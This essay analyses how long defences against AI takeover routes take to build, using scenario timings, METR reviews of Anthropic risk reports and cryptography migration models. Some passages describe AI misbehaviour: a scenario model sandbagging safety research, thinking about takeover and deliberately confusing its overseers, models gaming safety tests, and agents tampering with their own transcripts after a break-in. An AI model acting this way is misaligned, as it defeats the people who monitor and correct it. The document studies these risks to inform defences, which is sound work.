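Buterin supports a version of the first check. He wants people to have a slightly weaker AI working for them when they face a superhuman persuader. Giving one to everybody would take a long time, but he thinks it would be enough to start with the politicians, civil servants and company staff who make the important decisions.

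Kokotajlo doubts that a suitable system would be available. In the scenario, the only system with nearly the same ability belongs to the Chinese competitor. It is also misaligned, and American leaders wouldn't trust it anyway.

An older model from the same company is easier to find. OpenBrain uses the previous generation, Agent-3, to monitor Agent-4. Agent-3 discovers that some copies of Agent-4 get better at safety research when random noise is added to their internal workings, which normally makes a model perform worse. This suggests that those copies had been using some of their ability to do the work badly on purpose, and that the noise disrupted this. Other tests show Agent-4 copies thinking about deception and takeover when their tasks give them no reason to.

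But each result could have an innocent explanation, and the committee isn't convinced. Agent-4 also becomes harder to monitor as it improves. Agent-3 can't read Agent-4's internal language, and when people ask Agent-4 to explain its research, it confuses them on purpose. A company that keeps an old, trusted model has to establish trust again if it upgrades that model, so the monitor will keep falling further behind the system it checks.

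A machine-checked proof is only as reliable as the program that checks it. Ruthenis warned that a superintelligence could exploit a bug in the checker, or write a proof whose meaning people misunderstood. Using several independently written checkers would reduce the danger from bugs, because one bug would probably not affect them all. Misunderstandings are harder to prevent, because people still have to state exactly what they want. Secure software also needs trustworthy hardware, and Buterin thinks manufacturers of critical components will have to design their production so that others can verify what they make.

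Human experts can check physical defences, but they work slowly. If an AI system produced a thousand vaccine designs a day, experts could test only a few. They could choose those at random so that the system couldn't do honest work only on the designs it expected them to test. But random tests, like the weekly checks on Utah's prescriptions, would probably miss a single bad design.

A fourth method, debate, would have two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. Finnveden expects it to stop working for very capable systems, mainly because the judge can't access some of what they know. A debater can also make an argument so long and complicated that nobody can find the mistake in it.

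### How well can outsiders judge a developer's claims today?

Kokotajlo's scenario depends on officials trusting a company's assurances about its AI, so it matters how well outsiders can check those assurances. In August 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risk of catastrophic harm from its own models. The company rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

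METR reviewed that conclusion in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers thought Anthropic was probably right about models up to July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited, not because Anthropic's training or safeguards had made them safe. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one.

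METR (2025) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and thought that the model Opus 4 could in theory be doing significant misaligned reasoning without the company's tests making it obvious. METR considered this unlikely, partly because Opus 4 was not very capable, but that reason for reassurance would disappear in a software intelligence explosion.

The October reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Even so, examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have blocked the review or removed parts of it but did neither. Readers without the internal report still couldn't check the reviewers' judgement.

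Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from "diffuse sandbagging", but it acknowledges as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. The report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, which may catch ordinary mistakes but can't provide independent evidence that Claude is trustworthy.

More access helped METR with a different question, how much faster Anthropic's research had become. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how Anthropic gave METR internal training data, test scores for unreleased models and interviews with researchers from August to October. METR did not ask to test the unreleased models itself. Most of its team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or three times as fast would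 not have surprised them.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic's public report had said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

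Other people can't check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers go faster. A government deciding whether to start building defences would have to take METR's word for much of the case or demand the same access.

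Even complete access to a company wouldn't let inspectors settle whether its AI systems can be trusted. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. A model may do well on a safety benchmark because it learned in training to game such tests. Inspectors could measure how fast the company's research was going, but they would have no reliable test for whether a system was holding back.

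## How long would the window last, and when must safeguards be ready?

If nobody can reliably test whether an AI system is holding back, people may not know when to start building defences. They can still estimate how long each defence takes and compare that with how soon each danger could arrive. The comparison needs three quantities for each route to catastrophe:

- L is the time from loss of oversight until the route could succeed.
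- D is the time a safeguard takes to come into force, from the first plans to working equipment.
- A is the preparation already completed when people lose oversight, measured as the time it saves.

The safeguard is ready in time only if:

D − A < L

Suppose a safeguard takes five years and people have already done three years' worth of the work. They could finish the remaining two years of work before a danger that arrives in three years, but not before one that arrives in six months. A measures completed work rather than time spent, so it is zero for a committee that has met for three years without deciding anything.

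Security specialists use a similar rule, Mosca's inequality, to decide when to replace cryptography. *Cost of Delay for Post-Quantum Migration* (2026) applies this rule, under which an organisation has to act if X + Y > Z. X is how many years its data must stay secret, Y is how many years the replacement takes, and Z is how many years it will be until a quantum computer can break the old system. A hospital that must protect records for ten years and needs four years to change its systems should start now if such a computer could arrive within 14 years. Y corresponds to D − A, and Z to L. Most safeguards against catastrophe have no equivalent of X. An air filter, for example, only has to be in place when the attack comes.

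The slowest necessary part determines D. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) examines the protocol that secures most web connections. Browsers and servers already support post-quantum key exchange, which keeps messages secret. Post-quantum signatures, which prove who is at the other end, are further behind, and a 2026 survey found no browser that could check website certificates signed this way. D therefore depends on how long signatures take. The switch could take much longer in factories and utilities, where equipment can stay in use for 10 years to more than 20.

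### The shortest unprotected route

The window lasts only as long as the smallest L among the routes that still lack a working safeguard. Preventing a robot build-up for ten years doesn't extend the window if a pathogen could cause an irreversible catastrophe in six months.

The table applies the test to one safeguard for each of three routes.

| Route | Safeguard | L | D | A | D − A | Ready in time? |
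|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital attack | New cryptography in US federal systems | Days to 6 months (assumed) | About 14 years, 2016 to 2030 | About 10 years | About 4 years | No |
| Biological attack | Air cleaners in US commercial buildings | 1 to 12 months (upper end assumed) | 2 to 3 years (assumed) | None (assumed) | 2 to 3 years | No |
| Robot build-up | Monitored limits on robots and chips | 3 to 5.4 years (starting fleet assumed) | 2 to 4 years (partly assumed) | None (assumed) | 2 to 4 years | Possibly |

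The digital L is the least certain number in the table. OpenAI's agents have shown that AI systems can break into companies, but a lasting catastrophe would take much more. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found in internet cryptography don't help much with the estimate either. The two companies are keeping the exact dates of their discoveries secret, so outsiders can't work out how long the models needed.

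For the biological route, *AI biosecurity* (Smith and Naam, 2026) quotes Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT. He thinks people could turn a credible genetic design for an accessible virus into a real virus within weeks to months. He also says any single design might fail, as most projects in biology do, so an attacker might need several attempts.

The robot estimate assumes that 3 million robots can already build more robots when people lose oversight, and that the first doubling takes a year. If the doubling time halves after every three doublings, there are 24 million robots after three years and about 3 billion after 5.4 years. Nobody knows how many robots a takeover would require. If the robot industry were still as small as it is today, the build-up would take about three years longer. The build-up could also be far slower. Denain and Rivière find that production of all types of robot has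 recently doubled about every three years on average, and at that rate a thousandfold increase would take 30 years.

Plan A's supporters expect the monitoring technology to take one to two years. The table allows another one to two years for negotiation and legislation, which is optimistic for a treaty between rivals.

On these numbers, the window would last between a few days and six months, however long the robots took. If a digital attack can't cause irreversible harm, the first row doesn't apply, and the biological route limits the window to between one month and a year. The window would last years only if neither attack would be catastrophic, or if defences against them were already in place. Other fast routes, such as political capture, would also have to be blocked.

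When L is only a few weeks, almost no safeguards pass except the ones people finished beforehand. A respirator already stored at a power station has a D − A of zero, so it is ready however short L is.

### Ready safeguards can still fail

The test measures only whether safeguards are ready in time, not whether they work. OpenAI had already isolated its agents from one another, and the agents still broke into Hugging Face. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents also tried to tamper with their own transcripts, which people would use to find out what had happened.

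Several safeguards may all have to work at once. If three routes each have one safeguard, and each safeguard has an independent 80% chance of working, the chance that all three work is 51% (0.8³). If the same untrusted AI system designed all three, one hidden flaw could cause them all to fail.

It can make sense to put two different safeguards on the fastest route before improving the safeguard on a slow one. If two independent safeguards each work 80% of the time, and either is enough to stop the attack, the attack would get past both only 4% of the time.

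### What if people notice too late?

People might not realise that they have lost oversight until long after it happens. If they notice R years late and begin the remaining work only then, the condition becomes:

R + D − A < L

In *AI 2027*, the company and the government never recognise the loss of oversight, so R is the whole period before the attack, roughly two and a half years. Late recognition does not delay work that would go ahead anyway. For example, a utility that has already decided to replace its old controllers will finish on the same day whether or not anyone notices that an AI system has become untrustworthy.

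*Quantum Horizon* (2026) illustrates how much the starting date can matter by modeling how long Bitcoin and Ethereum would need to move to post-quantum signatures. If they start in 2026, they finish between 2029 and 2031, years before 2035, an optimistic date for a quantum computer that could break their current signatures. They run into trouble only if they wait until about 2033 to start and the computer comes early. The main difficulty is getting the networks' members to agree to use the replacement methods, which already exist.

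Recognising an intelligence explosion may be harder than recognising a quantum computer. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that even defining one precisely is difficult. They want AI companies to report how much of their research is done by AI systems and how fast their algorithms are improving. Current reporting laws mostly don't require this for systems that companies use internally.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that if each advance looks modest, people may never agree that something serious is happening. They suggest agreeing on a trigger point beforehand, such as when AI has automated half the labour of machine-learning researchers, so that governments have less to argue about during a crisis. They also cite Robert F. Kennedy's view that if the US government had had only 24 hours to decide what to do about the Soviet missiles in Cuba, it would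 have chosen a much riskier course.

A trigger only works if everyone measures it the same way. By Anthropic's 2026 figures, AI was writing more than half of code but doing only about a quarter of research and development work with just high-level supervision. The trigger is also based on automation, which could come well before or after people lose oversight.

### Faster defences and faster dangers

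AI could shorten D, but only for the parts of a safeguard that it can speed up. If it makes a share f of the remaining work s times as fast, and the parts run one after another, the time left is:

(D − A) × (1 − f + f/s)

If a safeguard has three years of work left, and AI does the quarter that is design and paperwork ten times as fast, the project still takes 2.3 years. If AI can speed up three quarters of the work by the same factor, the project takes about one year. Installing air filters is closer to the first case, and software fixes are closer to the second.

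Some delays come from rules. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the US drug regulator must announce advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead, which may have held up the authorisation of Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine. A better AI system can't shorten this notice period, though a legislature could shorten it for emergencies.

Urgency can shorten D as well, as it did when Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their own switch to the new cryptography.

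A technological shortcut could shorten L at the same time. The cryptographic discoveries are a mild example, since most planning had assumed the threat would come from a quantum computer. The companies' statement says "American labs are not the only research labs". It also cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research wouldn't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

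One shortcut might be to build robots much faster. If the doubling time halved after every doubling instead of every third one, growing from 3 million to 3 billion robots would take 2.0 years instead of 5.4. The next table shows how this and the other changes affect a safeguard that needs three more years of work. The margin is the time remaining when the safeguard is ready, and a negative margin means it comes too late.

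| Case | L | R | D − A | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 5.4 years | 0 | 3 years | 2.4 years |
| People notice a year late | 5.4 years | 1 year | 3 years | 1.4 years |
| AI speeds up a quarter of the work tenfold | 5.4 years | 0 | 2.3 years | 3.1 years |
| Robots multiply faster | 2.0 years | 0 | 3 years | −1.0 year |
| All three changes | 2.0 years | 1 year | 2.3 years | −1.3 years |

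The shortcut has the largest effect here, and AI help with a quarter of the work doesn't offset it. If 24 million robots were enough for a takeover, L would be three years under the starting assumptions, leaving no margin.

### Which work can wait for better AI?

Waiting for better AI can seem sensible because it may do the same work much faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a sceptic who would prepare only for the alignment problem. The sceptic argues that a misaligned superintelligence will take over, so other preparations won't matter, and that an aligned one can solve the remaining problems itself.

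They accept this reasoning for some work, such as searching for drug candidates by hand, which has limited value if AI will soon do it much better. They also see little point in preparing for nanotechnology now, beyond having a few people develop expertise, because they expect it to come late.

They give several reasons why other work can't wait:

- **The problem comes first.** People could use an intermediate AI system to seize power. A more capable system that arrived later would belong to them, so nobody else could ask it to undo the takeover.
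- **Early decisions last.** Governments are setting rules for autonomous weapons now, and those rules could affect how many armed drones countries build later.
- **Institutions and people are slow.** Treaties take years to negotiate, officials serve fixed terms, and a minister can't learn a complicated subject overnight.
- **Rivals can still make a deal.** Before anyone knows who will win the race to superintelligence, the United States and China might both prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources to a 20% chance of having everything. The winner would no longer have that incentive.

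The same reasoning can show which work on safeguards against the three routes can wait. Later AI could design most vaccines, find most software flaws and write most installation plans. But buying transformers, training crews to run a waterworks by hand and negotiating inspections all have to start early, because most of the time they take is spent away from a computer.

Physical delay also weakens the sceptic's argument, which assumes that a misaligned superintelligence would take over no matter how people had prepared. If the system needed time to gain control of the physical world, earlier preparations could still affect the outcome. But people couldn't safely ask that system to finish their defences, so they would have more reason to finish them beforehand.

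Preparation can also make useful AI help available sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest collecting the data that specialised systems will need, and changing procurement rules so that officials can use advanced AI for sensitive work. During an intelligence explosion, getting that help even a few months earlier could make a large difference.

### The case for acting early, and the case for waiting

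Chan and colleagues warn that once an intelligence explosion begins, "the window for action may close". Progress would be too fast for normal policymaking, so they want governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in.

Smith and Naam make a related argument about biology. They think people should judge the danger by what AI will be able to do when a strong biological defence is in place, not by what it can do today. If that defence takes three years, it should be tested against the models expected by then.

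They also think experts tend to underestimate how soon AI will master their fields. In one survey, the median expert predicted that AI would match a top team of virologists on troubleshooting tests in 2030, and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good forecasting record) said 2034. AI had already done so by April 2025. Doing well on such a test is much easier than making a virus, as the trial with 153 novices suggests. But the survey is a good reason not to rely on a long L just because experts expect one.

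One argument for waiting is that safeguards prepared early may address the wrong danger. Narayanan expects that even if AI automates every task people can clearly specify, progress won't jump, because people will still do the work that is hard to specify. He points out that many software teams already have AI write nearly all their code, yet they still need engineers and their output has grown only moderately. He would regulate fully automated self-improvement, where people could lose control, instead of limiting computing power.

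Recent experience supports his doubts about computing limits. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations would not have covered most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most capable. Early technical choices can also become outdated. For example, an organisation that has just installed one of the new cryptographic standards may have to replace it if mathematical attacks on it keep improving.

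Acting early can also cost more than it saves, but the cost depends on the safeguard. The air cleaners for US commercial buildings would cost about $19 billion to buy. If a severe pandemic caused $10 trillion of losses (an assumed figure), a 1-in-500 chance of preventing one would be enough to justify the purchase, before counting electricity and upkeep. The cleaners would also reduce ordinary infections. A cap that kept a million useful robots out of work could cost $240 billion for each year it was imposed too early, if each robot would have done $240,000 of work a year.

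Waiting usually lets people learn more before they spend money, but it can also increase the harm. *Cost of Delay for Post-Quantum Migration* notes that if someone is recording encrypted messages to read later, each month of delay exposes more messages.

### Does it matter whether an explosion is coming?

In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economics blogger Noah Smith (2026) writes that most discussions of AI safety he comes across are about whether AI will soon improve itself without human help, and whether developers should slow down to prevent it. He increasingly doubts that this is the right discussion to have.

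Smith summarises recent arguments for and against an imminent explosion. The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks one isn't imminent, because AI still automates only short pieces of research and further gains will take exponentially more computing power and money. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas agree that AI progress has sped up, but find that each step costs more than the last. On the other side, METR guesses that AI itself caused about 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to improve at AI research as it did at mathematics, where it went from failing at simple sums to solving famous problems within a few years. He argues that AI can check its own results quickly in both fields.

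The test gives some support to Smith's doubts. An AI system might help with a cyberattack or a biological attack without an intelligence explosion, and the same patches, filters and respirators would be useful either way. Naam's position shows that whether to prepare defenses is a separate question from whether an explosion is near. He doubts that one is near, but in December he and Smith published a piece on defending against AI-enabled pathogens.

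An explosion could still make people lose oversight sooner, leaving them less time to add to A, and it would make technological shortcuts more likely. Whether one happens matters most for expensive safeguards such as limits on robots, which are hard to justify if AI progress stays gradual.

Governments can do the slow preparation for those safeguards now without imposing the limits yet. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, describes a RAND strategy that recommends spending money early to keep options open, including on "break-glass plans" for responding to a crisis. RAND's aims include keeping a US advantage, which could make agreements with China harder, but governments can prepare early without sharing that aim. If limits on robots would take four years to put in place, and two of those years go into developing monitoring equipment, developing it now would halve D − A without restricting the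 use of any robots.
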